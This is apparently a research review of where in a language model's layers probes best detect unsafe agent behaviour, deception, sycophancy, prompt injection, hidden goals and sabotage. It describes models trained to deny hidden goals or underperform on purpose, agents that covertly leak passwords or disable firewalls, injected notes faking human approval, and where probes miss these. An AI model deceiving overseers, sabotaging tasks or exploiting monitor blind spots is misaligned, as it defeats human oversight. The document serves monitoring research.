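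| AgentDojo | 48.2 | 65.1 | 76.9 | 58.8 | 56.2 |
| Average | 62.3 | 80.7 | 86.2 | 62.6 | 65.7 |

When TACIT trained on part of each benchmark, its multi-layer version led AgentDoG by 24 points. When the benchmark was left out of training, that lead shrank to less than 5 points over AgentDoG's average of 61.1% on those trajectories. On Llama-3.1-8B, the single-layer probe scored 58.3%, below AgentDoG.

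TraceSafe is the most revealing case because the tool-use pairs came from it. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted to some of those pairs ranked 98% of the others correctly, but detectors trained on the other five benchmarks did no better than guessing on TraceSafe as a whole. A layer can therefore contain the information a monitor needs even when a probe trained on the available data doesn't detect it.

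### Training can move the best layer to the end

Jiao and Anderson also fine-tuned both models to generate the word "safe" or "unsafe", using the same training data as the probes. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 84.2% and the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.8%. Both scores were about 4 points higher than that of a probe on the best single layer of the original model, and close to those of the probes that used several layers.

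When the researchers trained new probes on the fine-tuned models, the best layer was now 33 of 36 in Qwen (92% of depth) and 32 of 32 in Llama. This fits the two-phase account, because the last layers specialise in the model's output, which is now the safety label. The advantage of the middle layers depends on how the model was trained, so engineers would have to check it again after further training.

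TACIT and SIREN both analyse text by running it through a model of their own. Their results show where a model represents harm in text it reads, but not that an agent's own middle layers would reveal a harmful plan.

### Deception, sycophancy and high stakes

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for three targets. To study deception, they used 306 true facts and a system prompt that told the model to be either honest or deceptive. The model's reply contained a fact with its last five words removed, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe used only the activations for this partial fact. The wording was the same in both conditions, so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction.

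The probe's AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 (34% to 63% of depth), and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. Bajwa and Poesio used layer 12 (38% of depth) because their rule was to break ties by taking the earliest layer. The task was too easy to show which of the ten layers is best.

Detection of the other two targets peaked later. Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, was easiest to detect at layer 19 (59% depth), with an AUROC of 0.940. High-stakes situations were easiest to detect at layer 20 (63% depth), with an AUROC of 0.949. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex properties take more layers to form. Detecting sycophancy requires relating the reply to the truth of the user's claim, and the high-stakes examples describe whole situations.

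The chosen depth also varied between models for the same target. With the same high-stakes training data, McKenzie and colleagues chose a layer at 39% of depth in Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio report that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, used layer 22 of 80 (28%) in the same model for deception. Both layers are proportionally earlier than in the 8B model, as in the brain studies of model size. But the groups chose their layers differently, so model size may not be the reason.

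### Prompt injection has no typical depth

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will retrieve, such as an email or a web page. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained such an attack. They tested every layer of eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and read the activations just before the model began its response. None of the test attacks, tasks or agent instructions appeared in the probes' training data.

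The best layer in each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, but its depth ranged from 6% in Qwen3.5-9B to 99% in Kimi-K3. Only GLM-5.2 had its best layer between 40% and 70% of depth. The researchers picked each best layer by its score on the test data, which slightly inflates these scores.

In some models, a monitor on a middle layer works almost as well as one on the best layer. The best layer of Qwen3-8B was 34 of 36, with an AUROC of 0.976, but layers 12, 18 and 24 scored 0.966 to 0.972 with slightly longer training.

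In Qwen3.5-9B, the choice of layer mattered much more. At one token position, the best layer scored 0.926 and the average layer only 0.718. The best layer also varied between layers 2, 7 and 14 of 32 across neighbouring tokens, so no rule based on depth alone would have found it reliably.

### Comparisons at a few depths

Two other studies tested truth and deception probes at a few depths. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes at 50% and 75% of depth with last-layer probes in nine models. Only one of its twelve comparisons clearly favoured an earlier layer, by 0.024 AUROC at 50% of depth. If depth made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one such result. The study concludes that reading the last layer "costs little".

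Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared layers at 20% and 66% of depth in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained a logistic probe on general examples of deception and tested it on four kinds of lie. The deeper layer did better when the model was following instructions to deceive a user about itself (AUROC 0.84 vs. 0.76), but the earlier layer did better when the model gave wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics (0.64 vs. 0.31). The study has no significance tests, but differences this large suggest that no single depth will suit every kind of deception.

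*Tripwire* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence that the middle layers carry safety information, a count of the individual neurons most closely tied to safety. These neurons were most common in layers 12 to 16 of Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, and mostly in layers 15 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B. The early layers had almost none. However, the count doesn't show how well a probe at each layer would work.

### Do the safety peaks match the brain peaks?

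The table lists, in order, the best depths from the layer-by-layer tests beside the 40% to 70% range that Cheng and colleagues gave for predicting brain activity. The models are the original versions, before Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned them.

| Source | Target | Model | Best layer | Relative depth | In the 40–70% band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | prompt injection | Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% | no |
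| Apollo Research | deception | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 80 | 28% | no |
| Dong and colleagues | prompt injection | Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% | no |
| Dong and colleagues | prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% | no |
| Bajwa and Poesio | deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | no |
| McKenzie and colleagues | high stakes | Llama-3.3-70B | 31 of 80 | 39% | no |
| Dong and colleagues | prompt injection | GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% | yes |
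| Jiao and Anderson | unsafe trajectories | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% | yes |
| Bajwa and Poesio | sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | yes |
| Jiao and Anderson | unsafe trajectories | Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 61% | yes |
| Bajwa and Poesio | high stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 | 63% | yes |
| Dong and colleagues | prompt injection | GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 83% | no |
| Dong and colleagues | prompt injection | Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 88% | no |
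| Dong and colleagues | prompt injection | Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 94% | no |
| Dong and colleagues | prompt injection | Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 99% | no |
| Jiao and colleagues | harmful content | Qwen3-4B | middle layers | not stated | unclear |

Five of the 15 exact depths are in the band. The band covers 30% of a model's depth, so four or five of 15 randomly chosen layers would be expected to fall in it. Without the prompt-injection results, four of seven are in the band, and two more are less than 3 percentage points outside it.

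The match is therefore loose. It looks reasonable for harmful behaviour, sycophancy and high stakes, but fails for prompt injection. These counts are also small, and many of the results share a model or a method. Both ranges are wide, so some overlap would be likely even if brain scores and safety probes were unrelated.

None of these studies measures both brain scores and safety-probe accuracy across the layers of the same model, which would be a much better test. OPT and Pythia would be good candidates, because the layer that best predicts fMRI responses is proportionally much deeper in OPT-13B than in Pythia-6.9B. If brain scores indicate where safety information is easiest to read, safety probes should also work best at a proportionally deeper layer in OPT. If they worked best at the same relative depth in both models, or deeper in Pythia, brain scores would be a poor guide even for choosing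 which layer to try first.

### Reading several layers at once

Engineers can monitor several layers at once. Combining layers raised TACIT's average from 80.7% to 86.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 81.6% to 85.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B, using only layers up to 22 gave 85.3%, so the last 14 layers added less than one percentage point.

One reason for the gain may be that different layers represent different aspects of harm. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine four layers of a model. Layer 3 mainly responded to particular words, layer 7 to concrete harmful scenarios, layer 11 to harmful intent and deception, and layer 15 to broader violations of safety policy.

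Combining neighbouring layers may help less. When Dong and colleagues joined the activations from three adjacent layers of one model, the average AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.956. The extra activations probably repeated much of the same information and gave the probe more noise to fit.

Some of SIREN's gain may not come from combining layers, because SIREN also replaced the linear probe with a neural network. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used only the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but with classifiers of 12.6 million parameters, thousands of times more than a linear probe has. Its F1 scores were 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, compared with SIREN's 83.8% and 82.9% on the same model and datasets. The studies may have calculated F1 differently and used different training data, but the similar scores suggest that a larger classifier can get most of the same information from the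 last layer.

But a larger classifier doesn't always help. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that linear and non-linear probes differed by at most 0.01 AUROC in all twelve model-dataset combinations. In the prompt-injection study, non-linear probes did worse than linear ones. Testing SIREN's neural network on each layer separately would show how much of its 8-point gain comes from combining layers.

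Some newer monitors use several layers instead of one. Hollinsworth and colleagues' deception probes all use activations from six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. A brain score that singles out one layer is of little use to this design, which already covers most of the depth range where the information could be.

### A probe can succeed for the wrong reason

A probe with a high score may have learned a feature that only correlates with the label. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), probes on Llama-3-8B separated harmful from benign prompts with about 99.7% accuracy at early, middle and final layers. But the harmful and benign prompts came from different datasets, so the probes may have relied on topic or phrasing. If one dataset were mostly commands and the other mostly questions, a probe could score almost perfectly without detecting harm.

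Such shortcuts can also distort the comparison between layers. Information about wording is available early in the model, so a probe that relies on it may do well at every layer, or best at an early one. The curve would then show where the shortcut is easiest to read.

The sycophancy probes illustrate how much a shortcut can achieve. In 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples, the model agreed with the user because the user was right. Suppose a probe only detected agreement and ignored the truth. It would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of other replies that disagree with the user, and tie with the remaining 29%. Counting ties as half,

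AUROC = 0.71 + 0.29 / 2 = 0.855

Bajwa and Poesio's probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on familiar topics, so they must have detected more than agreement on those topics. On arithmetic questions, which were absent from training, they scored 0.80 to 0.88. If that test set had a similar mix of replies, detecting agreement alone could explain most of that performance. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut.

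TACIT may sometimes respond to the topic too. In one trajectory, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changes them without permission. TACIT's score is already 0.81, above its threshold of 0.5, after the request and before the agent has done anything. Jiao and Anderson note that the same early signal appears in trajectories where the agent later refuses.

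### A model may not act on what a probe finds

Even when a probe has found the right concept, the model may not use it. Bajwa and Poesio tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B along their probes' directions while it judged whether a transcript was deceptive. An effect of 1 would make an honest transcript look as deceptive to the model as a deceptive one. On examples like the training data, a logistic regression probe and a probe based on average differences both detected deception perfectly. At the largest steering setting on those examples, the logistic regression direction had an effect of only 0.13, while the average-difference direction had an effect of 1.53.

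The prompt-injection study found a similar gap between agents' activations and their behaviour. An automated search rewrote attacks until the agent followed the attackers' instructions, yet a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations still separated these attacks from safe material almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

The researchers also used another language model to review 634 turns in which the probe had correctly detected an attack. In 31% of them, the agent didn't consider the risk in its written reasoning. In 47%, it recognised the risk but didn't respond safely. The agent stated a defensive judgment and acted safely in only 22%.

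In Qwen3-8B, probes for the presence of an attack reached an AUROC of 0.976 on the hardest test set. Probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed reached only 0.83 to 0.89 across the test sets. A monitor can still warn of attacks despite this gap, but the gap is a problem if the monitor has to predict what the agent will do.

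## What do middle layers show when the model's answer is false or hides something?

Middle layers often still carry the correct answer when a model gives a wrong one. The last layer can too, but a probe trained there only on honest answers is more likely than a middle-layer probe to have learned to predict what the model will output rather than what is true. Newer probes detect lies and sabotage in much larger models, but they combine layers from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, so their success isn't much evidence about the middle layers in particular.

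The strongest argument for monitoring a model's earlier layers is that they may contain information that the answer leaves out. This could happen if the late layers mainly turn general features into a next token, as the two-phase account holds.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They wrote 12 datasets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately.

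Bob's mistakes follow rules. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so "23 + 45 = 78" counts as true and "23 + 45 = 68" as false. In a dataset about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on Alice's prompts to predict the correct answer. On those prompts the correct answer is also the model's output, so the probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested the probe on Bob's prompts without retraining it. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC near 1 means the probe predicts the correct answer, and an AUROC near 0 means it predicts the model's output.

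To summarise the results, they calculated how much of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts a probe recovers:

gap recovered = (AUROC_probe − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

The ceiling is the score of a last-layer probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels, and the floor is the score of one trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. It used the activations for two versions of each prompt, one ending in each possible answer. In a harder test, the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. It scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about three-quarters of the gap.

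The correct answer seems to persist in the model's activations even when the model has no use for it. On the addition task, the model may need the correct sum to work out Bob's wrong one, which would explain why the sum is there. But Bob's rule about negation words requires no understanding of how the two sentences relate, and in the harder test the probe recovered slightly more of the gap on that task (86%) than on addition (81%).

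### Why depth matters for these probes

Early layers gave little signal in this experiment. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers became less predictable and sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer whose AUROC on familiar data covers at least 95% of the distance from chance to the best layer's score. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, this is the first layer to reach 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The rule requires labelled examples, but no brain recordings or examples of the model answering falsely.

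The last layer still contained information about the correct answer. A last-layer probe trained on Bob's own prompts with correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. The last layer probably represents both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give. The two always agree in honest training data, so training on it doesn't determine which one the probe uses.

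The middle layers are therefore most useful to engineers who have only honest examples to train on. Engineers who also have labelled examples of the model answering falsely can train a last-layer probe to distinguish the truth from what the model outputs.

Moustafa and colleagues also found that a probe can miss information a layer contains. In one of their tests, a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. Probes trained on ordinary lies usually rated these denials as less deceptive than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.14 at 20% of the model's depth and 0.13 at 66%. Probes trained on the same kind of denial, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive, scored 0.94 and 0.95. The training data mattered far more than which of these two depths was probed.

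How a probe is trained, and not just which layer it reads, can affect whether it follows the model's output. Contrast-consistent search, for example, finds its direction without labels, by looking for one along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. In the experiments by Mallen and colleagues, it rarely followed the output on Bob's prompts, but it recovered only 54% of the gap in the easy-to-hard test.

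The researchers also built a detector that needed no examples of false answers. It combined the probe scores from every layer and flagged prompts whose pattern of scores was unusual compared with the patterns for Alice's easy questions. The two best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. They also scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on two datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so part of the signal may come from the name change.

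"Bob" is also a much simpler cue than a reason to lie. Some of the prompts ask whether Bob *thinks* a city is a capital, so a wrong answer about the city could be an accurate report of Bob's opinion. The experiments show that a model can still represent the correct answer internally when it outputs a different one, which is a weaker result than detecting concealment.

### When does the false answer form?

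*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) suggests that a false answer forms before the last few layers, so it may already affect the activations that a middle-layer monitor reads. The study trained probes to predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False" under several kinds of instruction. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (44% of depth) and layer 21 of 42 in Google's Gemma-2-9B (50%), even when the instructed answer was wrong. The study concludes that the factual signal survives and that later layers adjust the logits. But because the coming answer can already be predicted at mid-depth, a middle-layer probe trained on honest answers could also learn to track the output.

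*TRACE* (2026) takes one question about astrology that 15 models all get wrong and plots how each model ranks seven possible answers at each layer. In every model, support for the truthful answer rises before a false answer overtakes it. That support peaks at layer 3 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B (4% of depth) but at layer 25 of 40 in Microsoft's Phi-4 (63%). A model probably hasn't evaluated a claim about astrology by its third layer. The truthful answer rejects the question's premise, and its wording may score well in early layers for reasons unrelated to its truth. One question is also too little evidence for a general rule about depth.

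### Models that censor

Models fine-tuned to make mistakes for an experiment may differ from models that give false answers because of their developers' ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, which often refuse or give false answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have learned at least some of the facts. After fine-tuning on honesty examples unrelated to these topics, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave 73% of the facts in the test across ten answers per question, up from 26%.

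The researchers trained probes on 306 pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. After trying every layer, they used layer 47 of 64 in Qwen3-32B (73% of depth) and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B (56%).

They then tested whether the probes could separate truthful from untruthful answers on the censored topics. The main alternative was to show the model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This method worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without the same censorship. The probe almost matched this method for Qwen3-VL-8B but did worse for Qwen3-32B. Asking a model directly whether its last response contained inaccuracies was less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

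The probes' training data included no censored topics, so their success suggests that the models represent something about the falsity of what they write. But the layer the researchers chose in the larger model was well past the middle. Asking the same models in a different way could also bring out the information in text, so it wasn't confined to the activations.

### Lies instilled by training

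The most important case for safety is a model that has a hidden goal and denies it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reported discouraging results for probes in this case. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so a model trained to claim that the sky is green isn't necessarily lying. It may have come to believe the claim or learned to produce the words as a reflex.

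To make sure their test models were lying, the researchers trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each version has a hidden behaviour that it denies in its answers but mentions in its written reasoning. One version assumes that the user is a woman. It denies knowing the user's gender, but when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "je suis allée". This is some evidence that the assumption affects more than the model's answers about gender.

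They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The median score of a probe trained on instructed lies fell from 0.85 on such lies to 0.52 on these models. They applied a new probe to the model's answer when it was asked whether it had lied, and that probe's score fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Each probe used a single layer, which the researchers chose for its performance on instructed lies.

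Some of this drop comes from the choice of threshold. The first probe still had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models. If its scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves with equal spread, that AUROC would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.54 at a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.68 at the best possible threshold. The probe could therefore still partly separate lies from honest answers, but it caught few lies at the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

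### A broader training set and several layers

Hollinsworth and colleagues later obtained much better results on seven of the same hidden behaviours. They trained their probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a "Yes" or "No" reply that is either true or false. The false replies contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them without knowing which model wrote them. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

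Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted to know whether probes trained on these checkable falsehoods would also detect falsehoods that can't be identified from the transcript alone, such as the denial of a hidden goal. They call these introspective falsehoods.

They compared four types of probe on the same six layers. Two types score each layer separately and average the scores, one with linear probes and the other with small neural networks. The third joins the layers and measures how their activations vary together across tokens. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers.

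On the seven behaviours from the earlier study, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier probe. A single-layer linear probe trained on FIBS reached between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on which of four layers, from 55% to 90% of the model's depth, it used. Judging by the best of these layers, about half of the axial probe's improvement came from its greater complexity, and the rest from the training data and other differences between the studies. At the worst layer, the linear probe did no better than the best earlier probe, despite the new training data.

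This only partly reverses the earlier result. The two studies used different questions and compared against different honest answers, and the axial probe did slightly worse than the earlier probe on a model trained to underperform in mathematics.

The table shows the axial probe's results on three kinds of introspective falsehood. The figures for censored topics and hints leave out the smallest models, where the probes were less reliable.

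| Test | Evidence of what the model believes | AUROC | Falsehoods caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored topics | it sometimes answers correctly | at least 0.98 | 86–100% | 0–4% |
| Following a misleading hint | it gave the same answer ten times out of ten without the hint | close to 1 in most models | 53–97% | 0–7% |
| Denying a hidden goal (eight models) | its written reasoning mentions the goal | median 0.91 | median 40% | up to 2% |

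The result for censored topics probably overstates how well the probe would work in use. The researchers kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers also came from at most 22 of the 90 questions, so the probe may have benefited from differences in topic between truthful and deceptive answers.

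### Does the probe track belief?

The best test of whether a probe detects more than wording uses a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs. The model recommends the company only when its instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer, and it always denies having such a goal. The denial is therefore a lie for enterprise customers but true for free users, although the instructions differ by only one line. At a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate, the axial probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones.

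An audit may also miss a goal that is active only in certain contexts, because a probe used in other contexts may have nothing to detect.

The results for the model trained to underperform in mathematics are harder to interpret. The axial probe's AUROC on this model's denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal. However, they had kept only denials where the model's reasoning mentioned the goal. If they treat written reasoning as good evidence of belief when the probe succeeds, they should also count it here.

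Cooney and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as circular. To test a lie detector, researchers must already know what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on models whose lies they can find in some other way.

### Sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on agents that carried out a hidden task alongside the one the user requested. In one set of tasks, an agent doing system administration might also leak passwords or disable a firewall. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes".

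The probes' best AUROCs were 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of simulated tasks for agents. The probes were trained mostly on short artificial conversations, which are very different from these tasks. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers had used all their training data.

The agents had explicit instructions to pursue the hidden task, and a probe could rely on the activations those instructions produce. The instructions alone can't explain the scores, because the agents also had them during the steps before they began the hidden task, which the researchers counted as negative cases. But an agent that developed a harmful goal without instructions might have different activations.

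### Four targets that probes can confuse

Studies of "deception" probes often treat four different targets as one. Suppose an agent tells a user, "I paid your rent." A probe might detect

- whether the statement is true
- whether the model represents it as true
- whether the model intends to deceive the user
- whether the model will do something harmful, such as diverting the next payment.

Whether a statement is false, whether the model represents it as false, and whether the model intends to deceive are separate questions. If a faulty tool reports that a payment succeeded, an agent that repeats the report makes a false statement but has no reason to represent it as false. A model writing dialogue for a dishonest character may represent a line as false without intending to deceive anyone. An agent can also deceive with a statement that is true but misleading.

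For simple facts, probes can detect whether a statement is true from both middle and later layers, so there is little reason to prefer the middle ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on Llama-3-8B separated true statements from altered, false ones with over 95% accuracy at every middle and late layer.

The quirky models provide the most direct evidence that middle layers carry information about what the model represents as true, independently of its output. The probes on censored models and hidden goals suggest that this also holds in more realistic cases, but they used later layers or a mixture of depths.

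**Intent to deceive.** Researchers including Bajwa and Poesio have detected instructed deception in middle layers. Bajwa and Poesio's probes, like those in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), are applied only to unfinished statements, so they can't detect whether a statement is true. But the probes may still be detecting the instruction to lie, which a model that decided to deceive on its own would not have received.

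A high score for detecting deceptive behaviour doesn't establish that a probe detects intent either. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Google's Gemini acting as an agent through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that model's layer 27. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. It had no access to Gemini's activations, so it must have relied on what GLM-4.7-Flash represented about the visible transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by training their probes only to detect statements the model believes are false.

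The evidence is thinnest on whether probes can predict what a model will do. In the prompt-injection study by Dong and colleagues, probes were worse at predicting whether an attack would succeed than at detecting the attack itself. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears, with AUROCs above 0.99. But the probes could have done this by recognising the trigger, and an unknown trigger might look different. The sabotage tests don't measure advance warning, because a probe scores better for flagging steps after the hidden task has begun and worse for flagging earlier ones.

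We also cannot determine whether a model's behavior is harmful from what it represents as true or false. Haralambiev argues that probes for inner conflict can miss a model whose harmful behavior fits what it represents as right.

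## How much does reading activations add to reading the answer?

Activations often add little to what a monitor could learn from the transcript or from the scores the model gives its possible answers. In one task, which was to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer, the gap between the scores of the two possible answers worked almost as well as a trained monitor that read every layer. On a second task, the same gap was nearly useless for one of the two models tested. These results are a reason to monitor both the output and the middle layers.

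To measure how much activations add, researchers have to keep the target fixed and vary what the monitor can read. A high probe score alone is not enough. Suppose a middle-layer probe detects dangerous requests with an AUROC of 0.95. If a classifier that reads only the text also scores 0.95 and flags the same requests, the activations have added nothing.

### Did the hint change the answer?

The most controlled comparison is in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026). It covers the open models Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B.

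In the first task, a model read a forum post whose author asked whether they had behaved badly, and answered A for yes or B for no without writing any reasoning. The researchers ran each post with and without a hint from the user, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and kept only the cases where the model agreed with the hint when it was included. The monitor had to predict whether the model answered differently without the hint. This happened in about 19% to 30% of those cases, depending on the model.

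In the second task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change. The data it retrieved included a planted note claiming that a human had already approved the code and telling the agent to accept it. The monitor received only cases where the agent accepted the code, and had to predict whether the agent would have rejected it without the note. The task used only the two smaller models, because the larger ones almost always accepted or almost always rejected.

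Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the conversation had ended. The researchers then added a question, such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?", and the modified model answered yes or no. Because the model could use the internal state stored from the conversation at every layer, the study tests whether access to activations helps, but not which depth to read.

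To check that such monitors can detect something absent from the text, the researchers either added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations two-thirds of the way through the model or subtracted it. The monitors learned to tell which had been done.

### Replaying the conversation

Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original conversations and three others on altered replays through the same model:

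- In the paraphrased replay, another language model reworded the forum post. For the code task, the instructions had new wording and the retrieved data had a different format.
- In the serialised replay, the original words appeared in a single user message, with tags to mark who wrote what.
- In the system-prompted replay, the conversation stayed the same but began with an instruction explaining that it was a replay.

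All four monitors had to predict what happened in the original run. The table shows their average AUROC over five training runs, along with two baselines that need no training. The answer margin compares the scores of the two possible answers, and self-report asks the unmodified model the monitor's question.

| Task and model | Original | Paraphrased | Serialised | System-prompted | Answer margin | Self-report |
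|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Hint, Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Hint, Gemma-4-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Hint, Gemma-4-31B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Code change, Qwen3-14B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Code change, Gemma-4-12B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

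The monitor trained on the original activations beat the best replay in all six rows, but only by 0.004 to 0.014. The 95% interval for this advantage excluded zero in every row except Gemma-4-12B on the hint task. These intervals may be too narrow because the five runs reshuffled the same data and so were not independent.

The result shows that a monitor rarely needs the exact activations that produced the answer. A company could store transcripts, replay them later and lose little accuracy, provided it still had the same model. The study doesn't test whether the text alone is enough, because all three replays pass the conversation through the same model, so the new activations still reflect how that model reacts to the post. If the model leaned strongly towards "yes" the first time, it will probably lean that way again.

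Changing the wording did more damage than changing the format. On the hint task, the paraphrased replay cost 0.07 to 0.10 AUROC.

In another experiment, monitors for Qwen3-14B were given conversations without a hint and predicted whether adding one would change the model's answer. The monitors trained on the original activations again did best, so their advantage doesn't depend on having data from the model's response to the hint.

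### The margin between two answers

The answer margin comes from the run that includes the hint:

margin = log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer)

A margin close to zero means the model only narrowly chose the hinted answer, so the hint may have changed its choice. On the hint task, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, only 0.01 to 0.05 below the monitor trained on the original activations.

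A simple example shows why the margin works so well. Suppose a hint always adds 2 to the log-odds of the answer it favours. If the language model gives that answer a probability of 62% with the hint, its log-odds are about 0.5. Without the hint they would have been −1.5, so the model would have chosen the other answer. If the probability is 98%, the log-odds are about 4 with the hint and 2 without it, so the answer stays the same. If every hint had exactly the same effect, the margin would perfectly predict which answers change when the hint is removed.

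The margin is also a readout of the last layer. The softmax function divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels out in the subtraction and leaves the difference between two logits:

margin = (w_other − w_hinted) · norm(h)

Here h is the last layer's activation vector, and the two w's are the rows of the output matrix for the two answers. This expression has the same form as a linear probe on the last layer, but its weights come from the model's ordinary training. With enough labelled examples, a probe trained on the last layer's rescaled activations should do at least as well.

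A monitor that read only the middle layers would not use this margin. It might recover similar information, but engineers would have to train it, whereas the margin is available as soon as the model answers.

"Final output" is too broad a term for this result. The letter A or B doesn't help by itself, because the model gave the hinted answer in every case, but the logits behind that letter are nearly enough to solve the task. Asking the model afterwards whether the hint mattered also uses its output, but works much less well, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80.

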